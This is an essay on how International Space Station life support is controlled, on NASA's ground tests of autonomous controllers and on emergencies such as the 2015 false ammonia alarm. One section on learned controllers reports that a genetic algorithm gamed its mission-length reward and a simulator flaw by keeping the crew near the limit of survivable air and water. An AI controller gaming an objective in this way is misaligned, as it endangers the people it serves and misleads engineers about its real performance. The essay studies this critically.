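People on the ground coordinate life support on the International Space Station because NASA never gave the station the supervisory software it had planned. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) reports that controllers send the equipment thousands of commands a year, and that the software on board is mainly for safety. Astronauts could carry out most of the procedures, but NASA has ground controllers do them whenever it can. The procedure for activating the air revitalisation system was nineteen pages long. In the first step, a controller clicks through several display pages to find a power switch, commands it to close, checks that the reading has changed, and goes on to the next command.

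Each machine still has its own controller. NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by the station's flight directors, describes a pressure control unit that can add oxygen or nitrogen by itself and vents air into space if the pressure passes 777 mmHg. But a flight controller in Houston with the call sign ETHOS, not a program, decides how the machines should work together. ETHOS also has to coordinate with Moscow, because the Russian segment has its own oxygen generator and scrubber.

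Managing the water takes a lot of this coordination. The oxygen generator uses up water, another machine makes water from hydrogen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and some crews drink and sweat more than others. The people on the ETHOS team do the supervisory control. They rework forecasts of the water balance several times a day because the forecasts are unreliable beyond three days. If they need more water, they can cool one of the station's water loops so that more moisture condenses out of the air.

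### Why NASA gave up the supervisory software

Jones doesn't explain in detail why NASA judged supervisory control infeasible in the early 1990s, but his history contains some clues. The station inherited its life support from an earlier American design, Space Station Freedom, which NASA cut back in 1991. In 1990, an engineer on Freedom's automation project had warned that complete automation might not be feasible because the basic processes and control strategies would need adjusting. Automation would therefore have required changing the machines as well as adding software, which a shrinking project probably couldn't do.

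The benefit may also have been small. Jones notes that in a 1966 test with people in a sealed chamber, the large volume of air smoothed out changes in oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity, so the machines needed little close control. The station also holds a lot of air, and its machines still use similar, simple controllers.

Jones also says little about the water system's requirement for automatic fault detection and recovery, which NASA specified in 2004 and dropped two years later as too difficult to implement. A NASA ground test had already run such a system autonomously for 16 months, so software could handle normal operation. Recovering from faults is harder, because the software has to tell a broken pump from a broken sensor and needs working spare equipment to switch to. Jones is not neutral on this subject, having argued with a colleague in 2003 that advanced control made life support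 more complicated without clearly making it more reliable.

### What the software does in an emergency

The station's software has the most authority in the three emergencies that threaten the air: fire, pressure loss and a toxic release. It first responds to all three in much the same way, by sounding the alarm, stopping fans and closing the vents between modules. This keeps smoke or gas from spreading and starves a fire, which in weightlessness depends on moving air for fresh oxygen. Astronauts can set off the same response by pressing a button.

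People carry out most of the emergency response. If a fire starts inside an equipment rack, an astronaut cuts the rack's power, measures the smoke through a small hole and, if the readings keep rising, empties a carbon dioxide extinguisher into the rack. If the station is leaking, the crew closes hatches one after another to find the module with the hole. NASA calculates that a hole 0.6 cm across would take about 14 hours to lower the pressure to the minimum for human life, while a 20 cm hole would take about 50 seconds.

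Ammonia is the most dangerous of the toxic substances. Water carries heat from equipment inside the American segment to heat exchangers mounted outside, which transfer it to ammonia that flows to the radiators. The ammonia is at about ten times the pressure of the water, so if the barrier between them broke, ammonia would enter the water loop until the loop's weakest part burst and released it into the cabin. The Russian segment has no ammonia, so the crew would take refuge there.

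*Ammonia Release on ISS* (Macatangay, 2009) gives the time an ammonia leak takes to become dangerous for holes of different sizes. With a hole 1.27 mm wide, the water loop bursts after 10¾ minutes, and about nine seconds later ammonia in the cabin air reaches 700 parts per million (ppm), enough to injure the eyes at once. With a hole ten times as wide, both happen in under 11 seconds. In 2009 the crew still had to press a button to close off the ventilation after hearing the warning, and NASA was working to make this automatic.

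By 2012, the software closed off the ventilation automatically. That year, Duchesne, Sweterlitsch and colleagues simulated the spread of ammonia in *Impacts of an Ammonia Leak on the Cabin Atmosphere* and found that this response was insufficient, because a fan in Node 1, the module next to the Russian segment, kept pushing contaminated air towards the refuge. The table gives concentrations 15 minutes after ammonia begins to enter the cabin through a 1.27 mm hole, with the hatch between the segments still open. Soyuz 1 and 2 are the docked capsules in which the crew would escape. A concentration of 5,000 ppm is rapidly fatal.

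| What the software stops | Entrance to the Russian segment | Soyuz 1 | Soyuz 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation between modules | 10,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 60 ppm |
| The same, plus the Node 1 fan | 2,000 ppm | 100 ppm | 3 ppm |
| All ventilation | 65 ppm | Clean | Clean |

A crew that closed the hatch within five minutes would also be fairly safe, with ammonia peaking at about 300 ppm at the entrance. But an injured astronaut, or one in the middle of a task, might take longer. Stopping every fan is the best protection, though the crew can't do without ventilation for long.

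### The alarm of 14 January 2015

The leak alarm went off at 2:49 a.m. in Houston (8:49 GMT), according to NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers*. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) puts the first sign of trouble more than an hour later, at 3:58 a.m. The earlier time fits better with Bergin's *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication* (2015), which says the alarms sounded at around 9:00 GMT.

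A reading from the accumulator, a tank that absorbs changes in the volume of water in a cooling loop, triggered the warning. Ammonia leaking into the loop would fill the tank. The reading jumped by 15 percentage points to 55%, according to the investigating team's notes, which Harding (2015) draws on in *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert*. Two seconds after the warning, three cards in a Node 2 computer failed their self-test, and ground controllers could no longer see the accumulator level. In 2009, Macatangay had given the warning threshold as 90%, so NASA had apparently made the alarm more sensitive since then.

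The software stopped the fans and closed the vents. Samantha Cristoforetti, an Italian astronaut on board, describes the crew's response in her ESA logbook. She put on an oxygen mask and went to the Russian segment with three crewmates. The other two crew members were already there, and they closed the hatch. A few minutes later Houston declared a false alarm, because controllers could find no other sign of a leak and everything pointed to a computer fault. The crew went back and began putting the emergency equipment away.

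Houston gave the all-clear too early. Harding reports that it let the crew return when it saw no rise in cabin pressure, but by Macatangay's figures a small leak would have taken almost 11 minutes to reach the cabin. A few minutes of steady pressure could rule out a large leak but gave little evidence about a small one.

Then the cabin pressure did rise slightly, and Houston ordered the crew out again. Engineers later concluded that the emergency response had caused the rise. Harding mentions the stopped ventilation, the equipment that controllers had switched off, and the breathing masks. This second false sign looked like independent confirmation of the first. An AI controller could make the same mistake unless it worked out how its actions would change the readings.

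Ground controllers then made most of the decisions. They stopped the ammonia pump, bypassed the suspect heat exchanger and vented nitrogen to lower the pressure in the ammonia loop. They did not vent the ammonia itself, which Cristoforetti says would have crippled the station for a long time. In the Russian segment, the crew tested the air, found it clean and took off their respirators. After that they had little to do but wait, and they avoided asking for updates because they did not want to distract the controllers.

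The only instrument that could have measured ammonia in the American segment with nobody there was in the Japanese module, and it was unplugged, so the engineers had to rely on indirect evidence. *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B* (Ungar, Rankin and colleagues, 2015) describes that evidence. The sudden jump in the accumulator reading implied a large leak, but a large leak would have filled the tank completely. A real change in the tank's level would also have changed the loop's pressure at the same instant, which didn't happen. Harding's notes do record a rise of about 5 kPa in the loop, so it presumably came slightly later. Controllers restarted the water loop and switched the faulty computer off and on again, and the accumulator reading returned to normal.

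At 2:06 p.m. Houston time, the crew, wearing respirators, reopened the hatch. Two of them went ahead to sample the air and found no ammonia. The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015) reports about 11 hours from alarm to reopening, including the brief return to the American side. The flight directors' figure of 9 hours may cover only the second stay in the Russian segment.

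### A false alarm against a missed leak

The false alarm took up a day of the crew's work and put half of the station's external cooling out of action. Ungar and colleagues report that the cooling loop was not ready to restart for four days. Lowering its pressure had left an 18-litre bubble of vapour in the pipes, and ammonia in the coldest sections had cooled to about −30 °C. Pumping that ammonia into a heat exchanger could have frozen the water inside and broken the barrier between the two fluids, causing a leak. A computer model put the lowest metal temperature above 15 °C, and a more cautious hand calculation gave 1.8 °C. Both were above freezing, so the engineers refilled the loop in small steps.

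A missed leak could have killed all six people. Suppose that *q* is the probability that an alarm is genuine, *C* the cost of sheltering for nothing, and *L* the additional loss if the crew ignores a real leak. Sheltering is worthwhile when

q·L > (1 − q)·C

If *L* is 10,000 times *C*, the crew should shelter whenever the chance of a real leak is more than about 1 in 10,000. This rule would be right even if nearly all the evacuations it led to were false alarms. *C* is far larger for venting the ammonia or abandoning the station, so those steps require a higher chance of a real leak. Houston was right to shelter the crew on weak evidence and to wait for better evidence before deciding whether to vent.

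*q* is hard to estimate. Duchesne and colleagues cite a NASA risk model in which the likelihood of a leak from a frozen heat exchanger was about 1 in 1.4 million, falling to 10⁻¹⁹ if the software and procedures worked properly. The second figure covers only one of three ways the barrier could break, and it assumes that the mistakes behind many accidents don't happen. An AI that used it as the probability of a leak would treat every alarm as false and keep the crew at work even during a real leak.

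Frequent false alarms may also lead people to stop responding to them. Bergin notes that alarms are fairly common on the station and almost always come from bad sensor readings. The crew in 2015 still put on masks at once, perhaps because they had trained for this alarm and knew how quickly ammonia kills.

### The computer failure of June 2007

On 13 June 2007, all three channels of the Russian segment's central and terminal computers shut down. The computers steered the station with thrusters. They also ran equipment that supplied oxygen and removed carbon dioxide, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Troubles of an old space station*. The shuttle Atlantis had docked three days earlier and could help hold the station steady. Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007) reports that air and water were in no immediate danger and that the crew worked round the clock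 on 14 and 15 June to find the fault.

Russian officials first blamed poor-quality electricity from a newly installed American solar array. The crew used jumper cables to bypass a power-monitoring device on two of the three computers, on the theory that electrical noise was producing false commands in the device. ESA's *International Space Station* (2007) had reported an improvement by 16 June, and the computers were working when the shuttle left on 19 June.

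The real cause took weeks to find. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), based on internal NASA reports, describes how the cosmonauts took the equipment apart and found wet, corroded connector pins. A malfunctioning dehumidifier nearby had been releasing bursts of moisture, and the corrosion had short-circuited a wire that carried a "power off" command. The designers had added this command to protect the computers from power surges, but the line ran to all three, so a single short circuit switched off all three computers, which controlled other life support machines.

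The jumper cables worked because they kept the "power off" line inactive, even though the crew had fitted them for a different reason. The cables also left the computers exposed to real surges until the cosmonauts installed new hardware in August. The crew needed physical access to install the bypass, which they could not have done by sending commands through the failed computers. In a habitat run by an AI, the crew's manual controls should therefore also bypass the devices meant to protect the AI's computers.

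IEEE Spectrum argues that this failure would probably have been fatal on the way to Mars. That is possible but hard to establish, because the crew restored the computers with what they had on board, before replacement parts arrived. However, the shuttle steadied the station while they worked, and a Mars crew would have no second ship to do that.

### What a return ship adds

A docked return ship limits the harm a wrong decision can do. In 2015 the crew waited next to two Soyuz capsules with six seats in total, so Houston could spend hours studying the data without the crew's survival depending on the Russian segment staying clean. Cristoforetti wrote that as the hatch closed, everyone probably thought "we might never reopen it again", in which case the crew would have gone home.

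The emergency plan also depends on the Soyuz capsules. NASA has the crew gather near them and, if there is a leak, check first that the capsules are airtight. When ammonia in the Russian segment is above 1,000 ppm, the crew moves into the capsules, where they can clean the small volume of air by breathing through filtered respirators. Above roughly 1,200 ppm inside a capsule, they would run out of filters and have to return to Earth quickly. In 2015, the commander chose himself and Terry Virts to sample the station's air because both sat in the right-hand seats of their capsules, and the person in that seat has the least to do with flying the Soyuz.

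The American Crew Dragon capsules, which also serve as lifeboats, dock at Node 2, close to the heat exchangers where an ammonia leak would probably start, so their crews might have to move towards the gas to escape it. In response, NASA planned to put extra oxygen and an ammonia scrubber on board the commercial capsules.

In November 2025, damage to a return capsule left three astronauts on China's Tiangong station without a sound lifeboat for 11 days. The capsule, Shenzhou-20, was due to take the previous crew of three home on 5 November, but China's human spaceflight agency postponed the landing over a suspected debris strike and then found small cracks in a window. That crew came home on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, the capsule that had just brought their replacements. An empty capsule, Shenzhou-22, reached the replacements on 25 November.

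The damaged capsule stayed docked for those 11 days and later landed safely without a crew, but nobody could have relied on a safe landing in advance. If an alarm like the one in 2015 had sounded, the crew would have had much more reason to stay in a sealed-off module and keep cleaning its air, and leaving would have become the better choice only at a higher concentration. An automated controller with an evacuation threshold set for an undamaged capsule would have advised leaving too early. It would need data on the condition of the capsule as well as the air.

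In January 2026, an astronaut's illness led NASA to bring the four members of Crew-11 home early from the International Space Station. Spaceflight Now reported on 7 January that NASA had postponed a spacewalk and was considering ending the mission early, and on 9 January that the crew would come home. They landed on 15 January. Life support played no part in the decision, and NASA had time to plan an orderly return. But all four had to leave, because the capsule was also the other three's lifeboat and NASA could not send it down without them.

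## NASA's ground tests of autonomous life-support controllers

The International Space Station flew without supervisory software for its life support, but engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston built such software and tested it on the ground. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) traces the work to 1995, when a man spent 15 days in an airlock connected to a chamber of wheat that absorbed his carbon dioxide and gave him oxygen. The software in that test monitored the wheat's climate and nutrients and raised warnings. In 1997 it moved oxygen and carbon dioxide for a crew of four, and from January 2001 to April 2002 it ran a system that turned waste water into drinking water. The software in all three tests used a design from robotics called 3T, short for "three tiers".

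### One delivery of oxygen, layer by layer

The lowest layer of 3T consists of skills, which are small programs that read the sensors and operate the pumps, valves and heaters. A skill can hold a setpoint by itself, like a thermostat. The middle layer, the sequencer, has a library of procedures and switches skills on and off to carry them out. The top layer, the planner, works out what the sequencer should do over the coming hours, days or months.

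In the 1997 test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days, and supplying oxygen for a burn involved every layer of the controller. Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso explain in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution* that burning uses oxygen much faster than breathing does, so some may have to be saved up first. The planner starts with the goal of a burn on a certain day and puts the necessary tasks in order. Oxygen from the wheat has to go into a tank without leaving the crew short. The incinerator draws its air from an airlock that is also needed for planting and harvesting, so the planner has to reserve the airlock and then change its gas setpoints for the burn.

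When a task is due, such as supplying oxygen to the airlock, the planner passes it to the sequencer. The sequencer picks a procedure that suits the current state of the tanks and valves, and breaks it into steps. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) includes the later system's code for one such step, turning a valve. The code first checks whether the valve is already in the right position. If not, it switches on the skill that moves the valve, waits for the position sensor to confirm the move, and switches the skill off. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the step has failed.

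Each layer detects its own failures and reports them upwards, which the engineers call "cognizant failure". The sequencer tries another procedure, and if none works, it puts the equipment into a safe state. The planner can then draw up a new plan. This works well for a stuck valve, but the check would pass if a faulty sensor reported the valve open. Remote Agent, a NASA design for uncrewed spacecraft that Dorais and colleagues describe alongside 3T, also compares a suspicious reading with other sensors and with a model of the machine.

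### Ninety-one days with a wheat crop

In the autumn of 1997, four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days. Wheat in a second chamber made enough oxygen for one of them, and conventional equipment regenerated the air for the other three. The 3T control software ran around the clock for 73 days. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, reports that the software by itself held the wheat's oxygen and carbon dioxide at their setpoints, sent surplus oxygen to the crew or into storage, chose the best available source of carbon dioxide for the plants, and reconfigured the system for each burn and each harvest.

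*Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software* (1998) reports that the engineers had tested the sequencer beforehand on a simulation of the chambers, pumps and tanks. People still had to step in, which *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, 1999) attributes to novel events, missing instruments, safety, and engineers' preference for their own tactics. Some wheat died when nutrients leached away, and staff had to plant extra crops and adjust the nutrients by hand. The software also had to prompt people for laboratory results that no sensor in the system could provide.

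The gas transfer software saved a lot of time at the control console. In earlier tests, engineers spent at least 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week, at the life support workstation. The software needed six to eight hours a week, plus six for each burn and three for each planting and harvest, for a total of 17 to 20 hours. That is more than 80% less, although the earlier figure may cover more equipment. Staff still had to watch other life support equipment 24 hours a day, and the crew spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, which the software couldn't do.

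The experiment was a fairly easy test of safety. The wheat supplied only a quarter of the crew's oxygen, so a mistake in moving that oxygen would have left the conventional equipment running. The chamber was also in Houston, with breathable air outside.

### Sixteen months of waste water

The water system had four stages. Bacteria removed organic compounds and ammonia, a membrane removed salts, an evaporator recovered more water from the leftover brine, and a final stage made the water fit to drink. Volunteers supplied urine and water from showers and hand-washing, but nobody's life depended on the treated water. The software handled more than 200 sensors and actuators.

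Bonasso and colleagues call the test "a resounding success of applied AI" and report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75% of the test period. The 6,768 hours equal 282 days, which is about nine of the sixteen months. An engineer still checked the system remotely every six hours, including at weekends, and somebody had to go to the laboratory when it needed restarting.

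The six-hour interval between checks was risky because the bacteria died if they went more than five or six hours without fresh waste water. During preliminary testing in the spring of 2000, a computer's power supply began to fail, and each time the processors restarted, they set the pump speeds to zero. After the first of these failures, staff needed two weeks to regrow the colonies.

The managers had people keep watch around the clock. After more restarts, they disconnected the software and ran the equipment by hand, because they thought the machinery was far less likely to break down than the controls were to fail again. After the engineers replaced the power supply, the managers waited two weeks before reconnecting the software. They cancelled the night shifts only after the software caught a failed pump. Catching one failed pump is weak evidence of reliability, but it was the first time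 the managers had seen the software protect the bacteria, which it had previously killed.

During the main test, a corrupted data packet stopped the sequencer about every six weeks. Its unread messages piled up until the message server crashed roughly an hour later, which also stopped the skills layer. The pumps and valves then stayed at their last settings. Once, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the final purification stage. Another time, the membrane stage sucked in air at high pressure, which ruined the membranes.

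The lower control loops had stopped along with the sequencer, leaving pumps at fixed speeds. The engineers added a watchdog timer to each subsystem. If a subsystem received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, it switched to a protected state. The evaporator, for example, turned off its heaters and pump. After that, network faults caused no further damage. A carbon dioxide scrubber would need a different protected state because it has to keep running.

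Ordinary breakdowns were much more common. Hardware failures halted the system about 25 times, and the engineers eventually replaced almost every computer. They had the software record the state of the whole system every 30 seconds so that, after a restart, it could resume a cleaning cycle where it had stopped.

A scheduler that the engineers added halfway through saved the most labour. The bacteria grew inside eight sets of narrow tubes and gradually blocked them. Staff had been coming in at night and at weekends to blow the growth loose with air, and sometimes they came too late. Once an hour, the scheduler compared the pressure in each tube with its limit, picked the tube that most needed cleaning, and turned up its airflow. By the end it was cleaning a tube every hour, day and night. The engineers call this their "best AI win", although they admit it was a simple scheduling problem.

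### How the software stayed out of people's way

Both tests needed adjustable autonomy because people repeatedly had to work on the machines. Dorais and colleagues report that in the 1997 system, a person could take over from any layer. An engineer could do the planner's job of choosing the strategy, or the sequencer's job of ordering the actions. An engineer could also control the oxygen manually and leave the carbon dioxide on automatic.

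In principle, a person, another program or the software itself can change the level of autonomy. In the 1997 test, engineers changed it from the control room, the only place where the test rules allowed them to issue commands. The planner could change setpoints and warning thresholds, and the software could take a faulty sensor out of use. While a person had manual control, the software kept monitoring and sounding alarms but did not overwrite that person's commands.

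A manual switch was not enough to keep the software from interfering with work done by hand. When staff manually cleared a blocked tube in the water system, the pressure in the tube dropped, and the software would normally treat low pressure as a fault and shut equipment down. The engineers therefore added a button labelled "Purge By Staff". For 20 minutes after staff pressed it, low pressure triggered a warning but no shutdown, and then the normal protection resumed automatically.

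The time limit guards against someone forgetting to turn the protection back on, but it creates two smaller risks. A real leak during those 20 minutes would not trigger a shutdown, and if a job took 25 minutes, the software would intervene before it was done. A better design might prompt the person to confirm that the job was finished, and restore the protection if there was no answer.

Handing control back to the software can also be dangerous, since it may have no record of what the person changed. Checking a valve's position before moving it reduces this risk, and the sequencer could skip steps that somebody had already done. But both safeguards require a sensor to register the change. If a technician left a hand-operated valve with no position sensor closed, the software would continue as if it were open.

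Manual commands in the 1997 system also went through the autonomous software, so manual control would have been little use if that software had failed. When the water team lost confidence in the controls, it needed another way to run the pumps.

The tests did not resolve how to handle conflicting commands from two people. The water engineers did not allow remote commands, for security reasons, though they often wanted to restart a subsystem from home. Schreckenghost and colleagues proposed giving each person a software agent that would settle conflicts and check whether that person's role and the situation gave them authority to issue a command, but they had done only preliminary work on it. Such an agent would need a rule for disagreements between crew and ground, and NASA's human-rating standard doesn't include one. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and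 colleagues, 2008) describes NASA's later, more gradual approach, with tools for automating the agency's written procedures bit by bit.

### Controllers that learned in a simulator

People wrote all of 3T's procedures by hand, and even small changes to the equipment meant rewriting some of them, so the same group tried machine learning. *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian, describes experiments in a very simple simulated habitat with four people, an air processor, a water processor, a crop, and stores of air, water and food. At each time step, which represented about an hour, the controller divided energy among the two processors and the crop, set how active the crew would be, and decided whether to draw on each store.

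One method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns which ones lead to the most reward. When the goal was a long mission, the program earned one point for every hour the mission continued and lost 10,000 when it ended. The other method was a genetic algorithm, which encodes each strategy as a string of ones and zeros, keeps the strings that perform best, and combines and alters them to make new ones.

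The common-sense strategy of using up the stores before running the machines kept the mission going for 56 hours. At first, reinforcement learning managed only 38 hours, and the genetic algorithm managed 31 because it could choose only one action to repeat. When the researchers let the genetic algorithm choose a sequence of actions to repeat, it found one that lasted 702 hours.

This strategy repeatedly let the flow of air and water to the crew fall very low, then released a burst from the stores. A mission ended for lack of air only if the crew spent more than three hours on less than a quarter of their normal supply. For water, the limit was ten hours. The controller therefore earned as much for an hour in which the crew had just enough air to survive as for an hour of normal breathing. It also repeated its sequence without using sensor readings, so it could not have responded to a leak.

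The result depended on the simulator as well as the objective. The simulator did not track mass, so water could vanish between processes. The 702-hour result is therefore not a reliable prediction about real equipment.

Klein, Subramanian and colleagues (2004), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems*, moved to a much fuller simulator called BioSim, which included waste incineration and power as well as air, water, crops and crew. Their learned controller kept missions going longer than an expert-designed one, and they attribute this to its "exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation dynamics". Nonlinearities are effects that are not proportional to their causes. Some are real, such as when a machine uses a lot of energy to warm up and therefore runs best in long stretches, but others are modelling flaws, such as a rule that keeps a crew perfectly healthy until it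 dies.

The published comparison does not show whether the learned controller exploited real physics or a flaw in the simulator. Both controllers ran in the same simulator, so a flaw would have helped the learned one just as much as real physics. Running the strategy on real equipment, or in a simulator that another team built separately, would be a better test.

Even a strategy that relied only on real physics could be bad for the crew. Mission length is a poor proxy for crew welfare, and a controller that searches harder for long missions is more likely to find one that the crew would hate. Safety limits on air and water would have to apply at all times. The choice of objective can also move a problem elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Control of a Simulated Life Support System*, Quasny (2004) trained a water recovery controller until lack of water no longer ended the simulated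 missions, but this result does not show what ended them instead.

Kortenkamp and colleagues suggest a safer use for such programs. A learning algorithm could explore the simulator and show engineers strategies they had not thought of, and the engineers would then write the control code themselves. Engineers reviewing the pulsing strategy could have seen what it would do to people and rejected it.

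### Empty habitats, consent and digital twins

In 2018, NASA demonstrated software running an uncrewed habitat. Missions to Mars may need this, because one plan that Dorais and colleagues describe would leave the crew's return vehicle in Mars orbit for two years before anyone boarded it. A mistake in controlling the air is less urgent when nobody is on board, but nobody can replace a failed power supply. A habitat whose hardware failed as often as the water system's did would need spare machines that the software could switch to by itself.

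CASE, another system tested in 2018, acted only after a person approved, which matches level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This suits decisions that can wait, such as when to clean a filter, but approval might take 40 minutes to reach an empty vehicle near Mars. Approval is also a weak safeguard if the person sees only the evidence that the software selects. The same is true for the language-model operators that researchers have since tried in a simulated lunar habitat.

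Engineers are also working on digital twins, which are simulations that run alongside a real system and stay synchronized with it. If the simulated temperature rises when a heater comes on but the real temperature doesn't, the heater or the sensor is probably faulty. Researchers used records from the water test to build such models automatically. Purdue University's habitat institute now has a testbed called HARSH that combines simulation with physical hardware and can set off realistic disruptions, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Resilient ExtraTerrestrial Habitats Institute at Purdue University releases its Impact Report*.

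A digital twin has to change as the equipment wears out. Over the months of the water test, some devices' start-up times grew by several seconds. A fixed model would flag these delays as faults, while one that adapted too readily would classify a slowly failing pump as normal. Engineers could limit how far the model adapts on its own and have a person approve larger changes.

### Whether simple control is enough

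Jones and Boulanger objected in 2003 that simple low-level control is enough for life support and that extra complexity makes it less reliable. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues write in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that NASA has mostly left intelligent control out of its spacecraft because people saw it as an unacceptable risk.

The water test partly supports the objection. When the membrane stage stopped, the other three went into standby without a higher-level command because their inputs had run out or their tanks had filled. The engineers concede that this loose arrangement made automatic planning unnecessary for coordinating the four stages. The test is therefore good evidence for well-written procedures but rather weak evidence for a planner.

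Advanced control is worth having only if it prevents more serious failures than it causes. Suppose that machinery fails *m* times a year, the controller keeps a fraction *s* of those failures from doing harm, and the controller causes *k* harmful failures of its own. The controller helps when

s·m > k

The water system had 25 hardware failures and a network fault every six weeks, or roughly nine a year. Without its watchdog timer, and if every failure were equally harmful, the controller would have had to prevent harm in more than a third of the hardware failures to offset the harm from network faults. The timer eliminated the damage from network faults, so this simple device greatly strengthened the case for the complicated software above it.

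The best reply to Boulanger and Jones is that the control a habitat needs depends on its buffers, the stocks of air, water and power that give it time to recover from a mistake. A stock of size *B* that shrinks by *d* a day lasts *B*/*d* days, so four astronauts who each take in 2.5 kg of water a day would empty a 100 kg tank in ten days and a 10 kg tank in one. Each machine can react to its own inputs if the tank is large, but with the small tank something has to predict a shortage and adjust several machines before it happens.

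Kortenkamp, Biswas and Manders note in *Issues in Integrated Health Management of Life Support Systems* that longer missions tend to make the machines more dependent on one another. Biswas and colleagues studied a lunar base with two weeks of darkness at a time, during which every machine would depend on the same batteries. They found it hard to write 3T skills that accounted for all such interactions, and proposed a supervisory controller that used mathematical models of the equipment. Even in the water system, the procedure for managing the evaporator's output tank grew from two methods to seven once the evaporator had to work with the other stages.

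Tighter recycling can save a lot of mass. The water system planned for the space station needed about 1,360 kg of filters and other supplies a year, while engineers expected the experimental one to need about 115 kg and half the power. That would save about 3 tonnes over the 879 days of the Mars mission described earlier. A larger water tank adds its mass only once, so designers could accept the more complicated recycling equipment and add a large enough tank for a crew to run it with simple controls for several days if the coordinating software failed. Some other buffers are much heavier, such as batteries that last through a lunar night, and software that can plan ahead is most useful for managing these.

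## Studies of crews working without help from Earth

Mission control can coordinate the International Space Station's life support because its commands arrive almost at once. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, just over 3 minutes to reach Mars at its closest, and about 22 minutes when Mars is on the far side of the Sun. A question and its answer take twice as long, and the communications network adds further delay. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) predicts a round trip of 5 to 14 seconds for NASA's planned stays on the Moon, compared with 3 seconds during Apollo.

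### Which emergencies the delay affects

If an emergency becomes serious after time *T*, and a question and its answer take time *R*, the crew can complete at most *T*/*R* exchanges with Earth before then. The table uses an *R* of 14 seconds for the Moon and 45 minutes for Mars at its farthest. The carbon dioxide times are how long the gas takes to rise from the normal limit to the emergency level with a crew of four, and the leak times are NASA's figures for the space station.

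| Emergency | Time to effect | Exchanges from the Moon | Exchanges from Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber stops, 90 cubic metre cabin | 15½ hours | About 4,000 | 20 |
| Scrubber stops, cabin with a lander's free space per person | 2½ hours | About 640 | 3 |
| Hole 0.6 cm across | 14 hours | 3,600 | 18 |
| Hole 20 cm across | 50 seconds | 3 | 0 |

A fire's time to effect depends on what is burning and how much air reaches it. The crew has to start fighting it immediately, so advice from Earth to a ship near Mars could help only with later work, such as clearing the smoke.

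Delay makes little difference to a 20 cm hole, because mission control is already too slow to deal with one in low Earth orbit. It matters most for emergencies that develop over minutes or a few hours. These include many faults that mission control now handles and that a crew or its software would have to handle instead. The table also overstates how much Earth could help, because it doesn't include the time engineers would need to think.

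Parisi and colleagues use a real failure to show what this would mean. In 2013 the pump in one of the space station's cooling loops shut itself down because the coolant was too cold. A flight controller began restarting it at once, while others worked out which equipment to switch off before it overheated. After half an hour they realised that the loop was still too cold and began to investigate a valve. The repair took a spacewalk and 12 days of round-the-clock work on the ground.

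With a 20-minute communication delay each way, a crew of four would have had to interpret about 30 alarms themselves. Two astronauts would restart the pump, one following the procedure and the other checking, while the other two decided which equipment to shut down. Someone would then test the valve. The crew would also have to keep Earth informed throughout.

Parisi and colleagues estimate how authority would shift as the round-trip communication delay grows. At 5 to 10 seconds, mission control can no longer reliably catch a crew's mistakes as they happen. At 1 to 5 minutes, the crew has to make some urgent decisions alone. At around 10 minutes, the crew has to manage the whole vehicle, and mission control is limited to planning and analysis. These thresholds are educated guesses, since no crew has flown with a delay longer than Apollo's.

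Delay also makes commands from Earth riskier. When Mars is far away, a controller on Earth would see a valve as it was 22 minutes earlier, and a command would take another 22 minutes to arrive. Parisi and colleagues expect that controllers would not risk sending commands without knowing the vehicle's current state. One solution would be to attach a condition to each command, such as "add oxygen only if the pressure is still below this value", which an onboard system could check before acting. This would protect against commands that went out of date in transit, but not against forged ones.

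The effect of the Moon's shorter delay is less clear. During the Apollo 13 emergency, controllers believed that a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time, the crew had to start up the lunar module and transfer its navigation data, and the transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedures as they went, while answering questions from three astronauts at once. Parisi and colleagues argue that even a delay of 5 to 14 seconds might have made this conversation break down. But in NASA's *The Planning Science behind The Autonomous Mission Operations Research Project* (2012), the astronaut Rex Walheim wrote from a simulated mission that a 5-second delay "doesn't impact ops much". Walheim's crew was having a quiet day, so both could be right.

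### The 2012 habitat simulation

Walheim was taking part in an experiment at Johnson Space Center in May and June 2012. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes the experiment. Four crews of four worked in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat. Each crew had three experienced trainers or flight controllers and a commander who had flown in space. They followed a two-hour schedule of 12 activities, including refilling a water tank, replacing air filters and inspecting the outside of the habitat with a camera. Eight flight controllers supported them.

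The researchers mainly compared one-way delays of 50 seconds and 5 minutes. They set aside the results for shorter delays because differences in training had distorted them. They carried out five runs at each delay: one without surprises, two with equipment failures and two with a medical emergency. In the runs with equipment failures, a valve in a simulated water system stuck open after 30 minutes, and a power converter shut down 45 minutes later. The researchers chose faults whose causes would not be obvious.

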